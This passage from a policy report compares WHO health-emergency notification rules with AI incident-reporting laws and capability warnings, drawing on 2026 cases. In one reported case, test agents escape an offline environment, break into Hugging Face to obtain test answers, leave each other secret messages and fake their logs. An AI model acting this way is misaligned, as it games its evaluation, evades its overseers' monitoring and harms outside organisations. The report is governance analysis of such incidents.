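| EU AI Act, Article 55 | August 2025 | Serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Generally yes, though non-binding guidance adds cybersecurity breaches |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary; published July 2025 | As Article 55, for developers that sign | Varies with severity | As Article 55 | As Article 55 |
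| EU AI Act, Article 73 | In effect, December 2027 at the earliest | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the gravest events | Market surveillance authority of the country where it happened | Yes, or a breach of fundamental rights law |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority in the 24-hour cases | In three of four categories |
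| New York RAISE Act | Start of 2027 | Essentially as California | 72 hours | DIGIT, a new state agency | Essentially as California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Essentially as California | 72 hours | A state agency | Essentially as California |

Of these rules, only Article 73 requires the report to go directly to the affected country, and only within the EU. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), California may share a report with its legislature, its governor, other state agencies and the federal government, and the report is exempt from public records law. The list does not include foreign governments, so an affected country abroad would still depend on the federal government to pass on the information.

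The required report also contains little detail. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, it covers the nature of the incident, its date and whether it was associated with the use of a frontier model (one of the most advanced models). By contrast, countries are supposed to follow an IHR notification with laboratory results, case numbers and the measures taken, which other countries can act on.

### The Hugging Face breach under these laws

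The July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, which led OpenAI to search its old records, was an early test of these definitions. Arnold and Llerena (2026) reconstruct the public sequence in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. On 21 July, OpenAI said that the agents were its own. It had been testing the cyber capabilities of two models, one of them unreleased, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access, and the agents had gone to Hugging Face to get the test answers.

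The public broadcaster KQED reported that Hugging Face, the affected company, detected and stopped the intrusion by itself days before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's own testing. But Hugging Face could not have known where the agents came from, and OpenAI had not noticed what they had done. A rule that requires only the developer to report would have produced no report during those days.

Nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited, so in California only the category for deceptive models could apply. Arnold and Llerena went through its conditions in July. The agents had used stolen information to complete their developer's test, which might count as deception or might just be a way of solving the task. The deception also had to occur outside a test designed to provoke it, and this condition was arguably met because the test was meant to measure hacking ability. The hardest condition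 to satisfy was a materially increased risk of catastrophe, since a limited breach at one company falls far short of mass casualties.

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Later that month, outside investigators reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. This makes the case for deception much stronger, though it doesn't settle the question of catastrophic risk. The larger problem is that OpenAI's duty to report depended on facts that emerged only from an investigation, when governments are supposed to learn from a report that an investigation is needed.

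OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office, but it may not have had to. None of the four outcomes that define a serious incident clearly fits. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* considers serious harm to property the only real candidate, but finds that "property" seems to mean physical objects, and the agents damaged none. However, the European Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models treat cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission will enforce the rules, so developers have good reason to follow its reading. Fischer and Presta report that the AI Office has since judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

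### The four IHR questions, applied to the same facts

The IHR questions need only small changes to fit an AI incident. The table applies them to what OpenAI knew on 21 July.

| IHR question | Version for AI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Is the impact serious? | Did the event seriously harm people, essential services or property? | Probably not |
| Is it unusual or unexpected? | Did the system do something its developer had not expected? | Yes. OpenAI had not expected its agents to leave the test, and no unreleased model was known to have done this before |
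| Is there a significant risk of international spread? | Could the same fault affect organisations in other countries? | Yes. Agents that could reach one outside company could reach others anywhere |
| Is there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions? | Might other governments restrict the model or service? | Possible, but hard to judge at the time |

Two yes answers are enough, so OpenAI would have had to report within a day, without anyone having to decide what counts as deception or catastrophe. The answer about spread was also correct, because a different OpenAI model had entered the Australian Medicare portal a month earlier without the company or the Australian government knowing. An international notice in July, two months before the email arrived, would have given the Australian government a reason to ask OpenAI about government systems.

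But these questions would flag nearly every AI incident. Companies offer the leading models worldwide, so almost any fault in one could affect another country. New models also often surprise their developers. A chatbot that gives bad tax advice in an unexpected way would get two yes answers. In the historical test, the IHR instrument produced nearly two false alarms for every real one, and an AI version that copied it closely would have a much higher ratio.

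One remedy is a stricter question about spread, such as whether the fault is likely to affect a second country before the developer can correct it. The Hugging Face case would probably still meet this test, because OpenAI did not yet know what else its agents had reached, but the tax advice would not. Another remedy is to require a yes on seriousness but count harm that the event could easily have caused. Either version would need a trial like the one Haustein and colleagues ran on the original, with different companies judging the same cases. Focal points broke the two-yes rule in 15% of assessments when they had nothing at stake, and a developer deciding whether to report itself has money and reputation to lose.

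### An escalation framework for AI incidents

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose a more elaborate procedure. It decides whether an incident needs international coordination ("escalate"), only a warning or some help ("alert"), or no international response at all ("discard"). An assessor works through eight criteria in order:

1. **Causation:** did AI help cause the incident, and how confident is the assessor?
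2. **Scope:** do existing rules exclude it, as they often do for military uses?
3. **Immediate escalation:** did a model assist with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did someone steal a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), or did the developer lose control of it? Any of these means escalation without waiting for harm.
4. **Pattern:** does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, the assessor judges them together.
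5. **Harm:** what kind of harm occurred, and did it reach level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale?
6. **Spread:** does containing it require more than one country?
7. **Irreversibility:** has permanent damage in one country affected others?
8. **Near miss:** did a narrow escape expose a fault that others may share?

Severe harm that spreads across borders triggers escalation. A near miss, or a cross-border incident without severe harm, triggers an alert. The immediate-escalation criterion copies the IHR's list of always-notifiable diseases, and the pattern criterion comes from DORA, an EU financial regulation that requires banks to add up related technical failures.

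Gomez and colleagues ran ten incidents through the procedure, varying some of the facts to see when the result changed. They escalated five, including a state-backed espionage campaign that used an AI coding tool, large numbers of sexualised fake images made with the chatbot Grok, and psychological harm to chatbot users. Two led to alerts, one about an exposed database on a platform for AI agents and the other about a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work. The three they discarded were a military targeting system, an alleged ricin plot in which nobody had confirmed a role for AI, and OpenAI's alleged failure to tell the authorities about violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting.

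Gomez and colleagues use these cases to identify four reasons why current laws miss incidents. The most basic is that the laws require confirmed harm before an incident is reportable, even when the developer cannot see the harm. If thieves copy a model, the developer knows about the theft but may never learn what they did with it, and under SB 53 the theft alone is not reportable. Gomez and colleagues would drop the requirement for confirmed harm where there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single party can see both the cause and the effect.

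Laws also apply their thresholds to one incident at a time. Grok users produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour at the peak. Each image might count as a moderate harm, but millions of them amount to a severe one, and SB 53 has no provision for counting them together.

Some thresholds are impossible to apply in practice. To report an infringement of fundamental rights, a developer would have to know every relevant obligation in EU law and recognize breaches in its own usage data. A precise number is easier to apply, but a threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion excludes a lot of real damage. DORA uses several lower thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients or a failure that lasts more than 24 hours.

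Finally, the laws are written for incidents that have a beginning and an end. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. This doesn't happen on a single day, and there is no obvious event to report. Gomez and colleagues suggest borrowing from banks, which expect a certain amount of fraud and raise the alarm when losses exceed it. Indicator-based surveillance in public health works the same way. AI developers would first have to agree on what to count, since each company currently measures psychological harm in its own way.

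The test is weaker evidence than the health studies. It used ten incidents, and the team that wrote the criteria also applied them, so it can't show whether two assessors would agree. Some results depended heavily on judgement. The fake images and the psychological harm reached only level 3 in any single category on the written severity scale, but they were escalated because the team assessed each as a cluster. The coding agent was chosen to represent loss of control, which is supposed to trigger immediate escalation, but it led only to an alert. So it is hard to say with confidence how the framework would classify the Hugging Face breach, which happened after the team finished its work.

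The causation criterion may also delay warnings. The IHR deliberately include events of unknown cause, because officials who wait for a diagnosis lose the time an early warning is meant to give them. An AI framework that excludes incidents until someone confirms that AI played a role would lose that time too. To avoid this, it would have to keep unconfirmed reports open and review them again, much as health officials do.

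### Near misses and the volume of reports

The Hugging Face breach also prompted proposals to lower the reporting threshold well below actual harm. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara of the research organization GovAI, recommends that governments require reports of near misses and of incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also calls for independent investigation of the more serious cases, better ways to trace an agent to its operator, rules on which records developers must keep, and a trial of safe harbours for candid early reports. Developers would have to plan how to fix what went wrong, and regulators would check that they had done so and share the lessons with the industry. OpenAI seems to accept part of this. It asked California in August to extend SB 53 to models still in training and evaluation, according to Goryachev,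 who writes about AI on a personal site.

The argument for reporting near misses is that they are common, while harmful incidents are rare. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a hospital study in which fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused no harm. Another estimate is that near misses happen up to 300 times as often as harmful events. A hospital that studied only deaths would have few cases to learn from, and would learn from them only after patients had died. The same fault often causes both near misses and harmful incidents, so a developer that hears about a competitor's near miss can check its own systems before anyone is hurt.

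One objection to reporting near misses is that agencies would receive more reports than they could handle. If AI caused one reportable harm a week and near misses were 300 times as common, an agency would receive more than 15,000 reports a year. Wei and Heim themselves warn against thresholds so low that useless reports overwhelm a system. A narrow law can also be defended on principle. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for basing its rules on demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms.

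A reporting system can succeed with a high volume of reports, though. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System, a voluntary scheme run by NASA, has received more than two million since 1975, or roughly 40,000 a year, and Wei and Heim consider it a success. It works because people have the job of reading the reports. WHO's focal points, by contrast, handle messages that may need an answer the same day, and could not do that if they also received thousands of reports of minor events. The sensible course is to handle near misses and severe events separately. Developers could send near misses to a national body in periodic batches, as Arnold and Llerena suggest for less urgent incidents, and that body could warn other countries about the few that matter to them. For severe events, a brief notice would come first and the details later.

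Any reporting threshold has to be clear, because companies exploit gaps. Some US states used to exempt encrypted data from their breach-reporting rules, and companies stayed silent even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this gap, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%, according to research that Wei and Heim cite. A duty to report "near misses" without defining them would leave a similar gap. The law could instead name the most important kinds, such as a model acting on an outside organization's systems without permission, and let a regulator add new kinds as they appear.

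Even a clear threshold binds only the companies that the law covers. New York identifies them partly by the computing power used to train a model. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) consider this a poor guide to what an AI agent can do once it has tools and access. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download can also no longer see how people use it. A hospital or a small software firm may then be the first to notice a fault, and none of the three state laws requires either to report it.

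## Warnings about dangerous capabilities before any harm

A developer may learn from an internal test that its model could help someone attack a power grid, months before anyone tries it. There is no incident, victim or affected state to report yet. The company holds the test results, and outsiders can't check them without running the model. The warning can also do damage, whereas news of an outbreak doesn't help a virus spread. When people hear that a model can find serious flaws in software, attackers learn what to look for and rival developers learn what they could build.

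### The nearest health analogies

Under the IHR, a government must report a single case of smallpox even if nobody else falls ill. Gomez and colleagues' AI version of this rule covers only what a developer observes once people are using a model, so it does not require reporting a worrying result from a test before release.

Extending the rule to test results would be difficult because AI capabilities come in degrees, whereas laboratories everywhere can test for smallpox and get a yes or a no. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024) reports interviews with 66 experts in government, industry and research. Many thought that current definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague, and some pointed out that a test designed for one company's model may not work on another's. Unlike smallpox, many capabilities are also "dual-use", meaning that they can help defenders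 as well as attackers. For example, a hospital might want a model that finds flaws in its software.

A laboratory finding is a closer match. Suppose researchers discover, before anyone is ill, that a bird influenza virus has acquired a mutation that could help it spread between people. Publishing the details might help someone make a weapon, and the United States has a federal advisory board to consider whether such research would be dangerous to publish. However, the virus is already circulating in birds, so other countries can collect samples and look for the mutation themselves. A new AI capability exists at first only on the developer's computers. It reaches other people when the developer releases the model, a thief copies it or a rival trains a similar one, and surveillance in an affected country would not detect it before then.

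### What developers already tell governments and each other

Many leading developers have a frontier safety policy, which commits them to specific protections when a model reaches a set level of capability. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that a policy sets out the tests a company will run, the results that count as crossing a threshold and the measures that follow. California already requires large developers to publish one. The EU's Code of Practice also asks developers to estimate when they might pass their highest risk level, so that authorities can prepare. In China, a framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI uses "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk.

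These thresholds are useful for a warning system because they mark when a model reaches a given capability. But the policies mostly govern how a company treats its own model, and a company can tighten its security without telling any foreign government why. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has reportedly tested its models for hacking and self-replication without publishing the results.

Testing agreements involve at least one government. Karson and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* says the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has agreements to evaluate models from the main American developers before release. A US executive order of 2 June 2026 asked companies to submit models voluntarily for testing 30 days before general release. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says the period was reportedly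 90 days until companies lobbied against it. Neither the agreements nor the order requires the US government to warn countries such as Kenya or Peru.

Companies share warnings with each other through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 the members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about weaknesses in models, threats to models and "capabilities of concern", meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security, for example to design better tests, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). This limit is meant to stop a company from using a competitor's warning to develop a product.

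The forum considers its first year promising. Its *Progress Update* reports that members have shared information about security weaknesses and safety protocols and used it to make their models safer, though this is the industry's assessment of its own scheme. The forum plans to include other developers and is exploring how to share information with governments. For now, a warning about a model's capabilities can reach five competing developers without reaching any health ministry or central bank.

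### Coordinated disclosure

O'Brien and colleagues propose making somebody responsible for passing on warnings about dangerous capabilities. Their proposal adapts a cybersecurity practice in which a person who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately and publishes the details only after the maker has had time to fix it.

A developer, outside evaluator or independent researcher who found a dangerous capability in an AI model would report it to a coordinator, preferably an office in the US government. The coordinator would sort the reports by urgency and send the serious ones to "defenders", the agencies and companies able to act on them. The aim is to give defenders as much time as possible. The system works only while attackers don't know the capability exists or can't get a model that has it. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that an office of 15 people could handle 100 to 1,000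 reports a year at an annual cost of about $8 million.

They also examined why people who find a dangerous capability might stay silent. Companies worry that governments will leak their secrets. Employees may have signed non-disclosure agreements, and a researcher who gets a model to work out classified nuclear information could face prosecution. Even people willing to report had no obvious office to contact.

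One of their scenarios closely resembles what happened two years later. During training, a developer discovers that its model has become much better at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer tells the coordinator, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirms the finding. Government agencies and the developer then use the model to find flaws and get them fixed. When a hostile country builds a similar model a year later, its attacks have little effect.

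The US government has not adopted the full scheme. O'Brien and colleagues wanted to strengthen a reporting requirement in an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. CAISI and the Frontier Model Forum now each do part of the coordinator's job. The proposal is also weakest on warning other governments, which matters most to affected states. It lists such warnings as one possible response, suggests intelligence allies as recipients, and leaves the rules for sharing across borders to future research.

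### Who heard about Mythos, and when

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave access to the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix as many flaws as possible before similar models became common.

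| Date in 2026 | Who | Notice or access |
|---|---|---|
| Before 7 April | Partner companies | Access, in many cases for several weeks |
| Before 7 April | Senior US officials and CISA | Private briefings |
| Before 7 April | Germany's cybersecurity agency | Talks, but no access |
| 7 April | The public | Announcement |
| 7 April | Heads of five large US banks | Private warning from the Treasury Secretary and the head of the Federal Reserve |
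| By mid-April | UK AI Security Institute | Access for testing |
| May | Large Japanese banks | Access |
| 1 June | ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | News of an offer of access |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations in over 15 countries | Access, once they meet security requirements |
| 12 June | All foreign nationals | US ban on using two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 |
| 30 June | All foreign nationals | US government lifts the ban |
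| September | ENISA | Access to Mythos 5 for testing |

American banks heard the warning on the first day, but it was hard to pass on. The Yale Journal on Regulation's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* reports that the meeting produced no written record, and proposes that regulators give attendees a written summary. Regulators elsewhere had to improvise, and the Bank of Canada met Canada's main banks that Friday, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI*.

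European governments were mostly left out. Politico asked eight European cybersecurity agencies about Mythos and found that only the German one had been in contact with Anthropic, according to Heise's *Anthropic*. A minister confirmed to Politico that Britain's AI Security Institute had tested the model, The Decoder reported. But not everyone in Britain had advance notice. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, described waking up to find that Anthropic might have found a way to "crack the whole cyber risk world open", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is briefing the Financial Stability Board*.

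Bailey also chairs the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from 24 countries and jurisdictions. Within about a week of the announcement, the board was collecting what its members knew to share it more widely. Members were concerned that having so little access put financial systems outside the United States at a disadvantage, according to Claims Journal's *Global Financial Watchdog to Share Insights on Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026). Bailey then invited Anthropic to brief the finance ministries and central banks of the G20 group of large economies.

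This was the nearest thing to a WHO alert in the episode. It could start quickly because the Financial Stability Board already existed and its members already talked to each other. The board also reaches about 70 other jurisdictions through regional groups, according to its *FSB Chair warns of risks arising from frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) models* (2026). But the board's remit is finance, so it could not do the same for hospitals or water companies.

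The European Commission spent weeks asking for access. By 11 May it had met Anthropic four or five times without success, according to Schaefer (2026) in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, a French member of the European Parliament, argued that Europe could not claim autonomy "if Washington decides which AI models we are allowed to see". The White House opposed wider access on security grounds. When Anthropic offered ENISA access, the EU still had to set up a secure way for the agency to use the model, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*.

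Before ENISA could start, another warning, passed on in a chance conversation, made matters worse. On 11 June Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, was on a call with White House officials about something else when he mentioned a weakness his team had found in Fable 5. The officials suggested he tell the Treasury Secretary, and he did so the same day, as Fortune (2026) reported. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those who worked for American companies or defended allied countries' networks. Anthropic responded by suspending both models for everyone, so defenders in the United States lost access as well as those abroad.

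ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September, five months after the original announcement. But it had access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*, so long delays are not inevitable. Testers with access to one version may also have to wait for the next. Techzine reported that neither ENISA nor the British institute had received the newer Mythos 5.1 at that point.

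Most of what a warning should contain was public on 7 April. Excluded countries also benefited from the repairs, because a fix to a widely used browser or operating system protects users everywhere. But they did not have the partners' weeks of preparation, and they could not use the model to check software that no partner was examining, such as a tax office's own systems. An earlier notice would have given them time to prepare, but checking their own software would still have required access to the model, which is a separate matter and harder to negotiate.

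### A hypothetical weakness in encryption

Organisations can take years to replace an encryption method, so they need to hear about a weakness in one much earlier than they would an ordinary software flaw. Suppose a developer's AI model finds a new attack on a method meant to withstand quantum computers. The attack would need a quantum computer, and it doesn't break the versions that governments have approved as standards.

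The developer could show the work privately to independent cryptographers, then publish it in full with their assessment of which standards are still safe, whether the attack is likely to improve and what organisations should do in the meantime.

Every country could then see the discovery, an independent assessment of it and the recommended action at the same time. With Mythos, the first public account came from the company that built the model, and most governments could not check it. Full publication would be reasonable in this case because criminals could not yet use the attack, but it would be reckless for a flaw they could exploit immediately.

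Suppose the model also finds a weakness in encryption that banks and governments rely on. The developer tells its home state, which keeps the details secret but publicly urges everyone to switch to newer methods sooner. Other governments would learn that they should hurry, but not what the weakness was.

That may be as much as anyone could safely announce. It would give other countries something to do without showing attackers how to exploit the problem. But a ministry deciding whether to spend millions on new equipment would have to take the advice on trust, and it could easily confuse the two discoveries. Numbered notices would at least make clear which discovery each piece of advice refers to.

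### What a capability notice could contain

A useful notice could fit on one page. The table shows what a notice about Mythos might have contained in early June 2026, based mainly on Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) and the company's earlier announcements.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Domain | Finding and exploiting flaws in software |
| Level reached | Better than all but the most skilled people; more than 10,000 serious flaws found by the company and its partners |
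| Confidence | High that the capability is real, since about 50 partners have used the model; many individual flaws still need checking |
| Safeguards | No general release; users must meet security requirements |
| Time until others have it | 6 to 12 months, by Anthropic's estimate |
| Defensive step advised | Prepare to install security updates faster, and assign staff to check and repair reported flaws |

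None of this would teach anyone to build the model or attack a particular system. O'Brien and colleagues would also keep a model's architecture, training data and training methods out of reports, because competitors or thieves could use them. They would add full test results and details of the computing power used to the list above, but some of that need not go beyond the coordinator.

A notice should omit the details of individual flaws until someone has fixed them. For many of the flaws that Mythos found, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the written details. The code does not reveal the details, but once they are public, anyone can use it to confirm that the company had them earlier. A notice could likewise include a hash of its supporting evidence.

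The estimate of how long others will take is the least certain item, and probably the most useful for planning. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the director of the Frontier Model Forum told a congressional subcommittee that Mythos had followed a long trend. Researchers had predicted in early 2025 that the best score on a demanding software engineering test would reach 87% by early 2026. The leading models scored about 80% at the beginning of that year, and Mythos scored 93%. Meserole argued that its abilities "should not have come as a surprise", yet policymakers knew little about the trend. No office was responsible for turning the forecast into a warning.

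A developer could send the notice when a model first crosses a threshold in the company's own safety policy. The Frontier Model Forum warns that short deadlines for incident reports can make the reports unreliable if developers are expected to have completed their analysis by then. For a capability notice, a developer can avoid this problem by stating low confidence at first and raising it in a later version. Testing by an outside institute would also help, because companies have commercial reasons to exaggerate what their models can do and also have reasons to keep quiet.

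### Secrecy, national security and the race to copy

Developers can object that even a short notice reveals commercial secrets. A competitor would learn how far they had got, and investors might react. Meserole told Congress that companies also want clearer guidance on what antitrust and export control law lets them share. The notice can leave out how the developer achieved the result, and the law can exempt the notice from public records requests and restrict how recipients use it. These measures would not hide that a company is ahead, but developers usually announce that themselves when they release a model, so the notice would mainly reveal it earlier.

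The national security objection is harder to answer. A government may want to use a capability against its adversaries before they can defend themselves, and Anthropic engineers reportedly help the US National Security Agency use Mythos in cyber operations. A government may also fear that a notice sent to dozens of countries will leak. But countries run much of the same software, so an attack on a foreign supplier can also disrupt American hospitals and banks. That is a good reason to warn allies, though it is less likely to persuade Washington to warn China, even though Karson and Koh report that Mythos has caused significant concern among Chinese specialists in AI risk.

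A notice might also encourage others to copy the capability by proving that it is possible. This risk was probably small for Mythos. At least one competitor was already close, so secrecy would have delayed defenders more than competitors. By the end of April, a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed a complex hacking exercise designed by the British institute.

An unexpected advance in designing pathogens would be different, because few people might be looking for it and a vaccine takes far longer to produce than a software update. It would make sense to send the full notice only to the few agencies able to prepare a defence, and to tell other governments only the protective step, such as asking companies that make DNA to screen orders more strictly.

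## Checking reports that governments or companies have not made

A capability notice, like any official report, depends on somebody choosing to send it. The IHR also cover events that a government has not reported, either because it doesn't know about them or because it prefers to keep quiet. Under Articles 9 and 10, WHO can ask the government whether a rumour is true.

### How WHO verifies a report

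Hamblion, in *IHR Operational Processes*, and Almiron, in *International Health Regulations (IHR) Operational processes*, describe how WHO's staff apply the two articles. The procedure runs like this:

1. WHO picks up a report from a newspaper, a doctor, another country or any other unofficial source. It may keep the source's identity confidential if it has good reason to.
2. WHO assesses the report. If there are strong indications that the event could matter internationally, it asks the state concerned to verify it, through its regional contact point or its office in the country. It must try this before acting on the report.
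3. The state has 24 hours to acknowledge the request and supply whatever public health information it has.
4. WHO offers to help the state assess the risk of international spread and the adequacy of its control measures. The offer can include international experts to support the national authorities on site.
5. If the state declines and the risk is serious enough, WHO should tell other states what it knows, taking the state's views into account.

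Under the original text of the last step, WHO "may" tell other states. The 2024 amendments changed "may" to "should", according to the text published by the European Commission.

WHO staff can't enter a hospital, take a sample or read a laboratory's records unless the government lets them, and the IHR set no penalty for a state that ignores a request. WHO's main way to put pressure on a government is the possibility that it will tell everyone else.

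WHO is freer to share a rumour than an official notification. The rule that stops it from passing a state's information to other states covers only what governments themselves report, not what WHO finds in a newspaper. A government that stays silent may therefore lose some control over who hears the news and in what form.

Other states can also start the process. A state that finds evidence of a health risk outside its own territory, such as an infected traveller or a contaminated shipment, must tell WHO within 24 hours. Of the situations the IHR cover, this one most closely resembles the usual AI incident, whose cause lies abroad.

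### From 60,000 items to 35 events

One of the oldest unofficial sources is ProMED, the Program for Monitoring Emerging Diseases, an email list and website that began in 1994. Readers send in local news and rumours, and specialist moderators check them, add comments and publish them. On 10 February 2003, ProMED published a question about an unexplained outbreak in Guangzhou, in southern China. WHO asked the Chinese government about the outbreak, which turned out to be SARS, and the next day the government acknowledged 305 cases and five deaths. WHO had no clear authority to act on such reports until the 2005 revision of the International Health Regulations. ProMED has never had secure funding, and in 2023 some of its moderators stopped work in a dispute over unpaid stipends.

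WHO also runs its own monitoring system, Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources. Software gathers news articles, official web pages and ProMED's posts in many languages, and analysts read what it picks out. Hamblion and Almiron give the same monthly averages for all of WHO's intelligence work.

| Stage | Average per month |
|---|---|
| Pieces of information scanned | 60,000 |
| Relevant signals | 1,000 |
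| Signals passed to WHO's emergency programme | 40 |
| New events | 35 |
| Notices to national focal points on the Event Information Site | 10 |
| Rapid risk assessments | 5 |
| Public notices in *Disease Outbreak News* | 5 |

Software and analysts discard more than 98% of the items at the first stage and 96% of the remaining signals at the next. This filtering helps the governments that have to respond, because an office with three staff can answer a few serious questions a year but not a query about every news report. The figures don't show how many of the 35 events WHO discovered and how many it learned about from governments.

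Governments often reply late. In 2022, 66% of replies to verification requests arrived within 24 to 48 hours, although the treaty allows only 24. In the Americas, focal points answered within 48 hours in 42% of cases between 2007 and 2012, 39% in the next five years and 48% in the five after that, according to Almiron, who works at the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), WHO's regional office there. The region had only 538 requests in those 15 years, or about three a month.

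To make slow responses visible, PAHO has sent the region's focal points a monthly report since January 2022 on the notifications and verification requests it has handled, including how quickly countries answered. It also sends each country an annual report on its own record. The published response rates stop in May 2022, so they can't show whether the reports have worked, but the reports cost almost nothing and need no new legal power.

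### Wuhan, December 2019 and January 2020

On 30 December 2019, internal notices from Wuhan's health authority about an unexplained pneumonia leaked onto Chinese social media. ProMED published a request for information that night. On 31 December, the city's health commission posted a statement on its website reporting 27 cases, seven of them severe. WHO's office in Beijing found the statement, and WHO's monitoring system picked up the ProMED post. Taiwan, which is not a WHO member, emailed WHO the same day to ask what it knew.

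WHO asked China for information on 1 January 2020, then asked again and offered help on 2 January. Chinese officials replied on 3 January with details of 44 patients, 11 of them severely ill. The reply took about twice as long as the treaty allows. On 5 January WHO posted a notice for every country's focal point and published its first public report.

Governments everywhere had an official account within a week of the leak, without depending on China to notify WHO. WHO's fuller chronology of mid-2020 showed that its own staff had come across the city's statement, although many people had come to believe that China reported the outbreak to WHO on 31 December.

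But WHO could not check China's answer. At least one Chinese laboratory had sequenced the new virus by the time China replied, yet nobody published the genome until 11 January. WHO's staff first visited Wuhan on 20 January, when China allowed a small team in for two days, and China publicly confirmed spread between people that same day. The procedure quickly established that there was an outbreak, but WHO depended for almost three weeks on what China chose to tell it about whether people were infecting each other, the question that mattered most to other countries.

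### Tanzania, 2025 and 2019

On 10 January 2025 WHO received what it considered reliable reports from inside Tanzania of suspected Marburg virus disease, a haemorrhagic fever related to Ebola, in the north-western region of Kagera. It told its member states, and on 14 January it publicly announced nine suspected cases, including eight deaths. The next day Tanzania's health minister, Jenista Mhagama, said laboratory tests on all the suspected cases had been negative.

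On 20 January President Samia Suluhu Hassan confirmed the outbreak at a press conference in Dodoma, with the head of WHO beside her. One of 26 samples had tested positive. By the time Tanzania declared the outbreak over on 13 March, it had counted two confirmed and eight probable cases, all of them fatal.

The minister's denial may have been accurate when she made it, because the samples tested by then may have been negative. WHO acted differently here by publishing a suspicion before the government had agreed to it. Neighbouring Rwanda, Burundi and Uganda could then look for cases during the six days when Tanzania officially had none. It is less clear whether the publicity also led to the confirmation, because health workers were still collecting samples and a positive result might have become public anyway.

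An earlier dispute in the same country ended less well. In September 2019 WHO heard unofficially that a woman had died of suspected Ebola in Dar es Salaam and that a test had been positive. Tanzania said it had no Ebola. WHO asked it to send samples to an outside laboratory for a second test, but it did not. On 21 September WHO issued an unusually blunt statement that it had not received the clinical data or test results it needed, and Tanzania summoned WHO's representative to explain. WHO could neither confirm Ebola nor rule it out, so other governments learned little more than that there was a doubt.

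In all three disputes, the state being questioned held the decisive evidence, which was a sample or a genome. For AI, the equivalent evidence is usually in a company's computer records.

### How AI incidents have come to light

GovAI points out that, despite the reporting laws, the public has learned of recent AI incidents in other ways. The table shows five incidents from 2026.

| Model and what it affected | Who brought it to light |
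|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents, at Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which noticed the intrusion but could not tell whose agents were responsible |
| An OpenAI model, at Australia's Medicare statistics portal | OpenAI, when it searched its old records |
| Anthropic's models, at three outside organisations | Anthropic, days after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face |
| Google's Gemini, at three companies, during an outside laboratory's test | *The Wall Street Journal* |
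| Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, at an outside software project | The UK AI Security Institute, which was running the test |

The Gemini case is the closest to a disease rumour. According to Fischer and Presta, Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only because the newspaper had asked it for comment. The reporter's question worked as a verification request, although Google had no duty to answer it.

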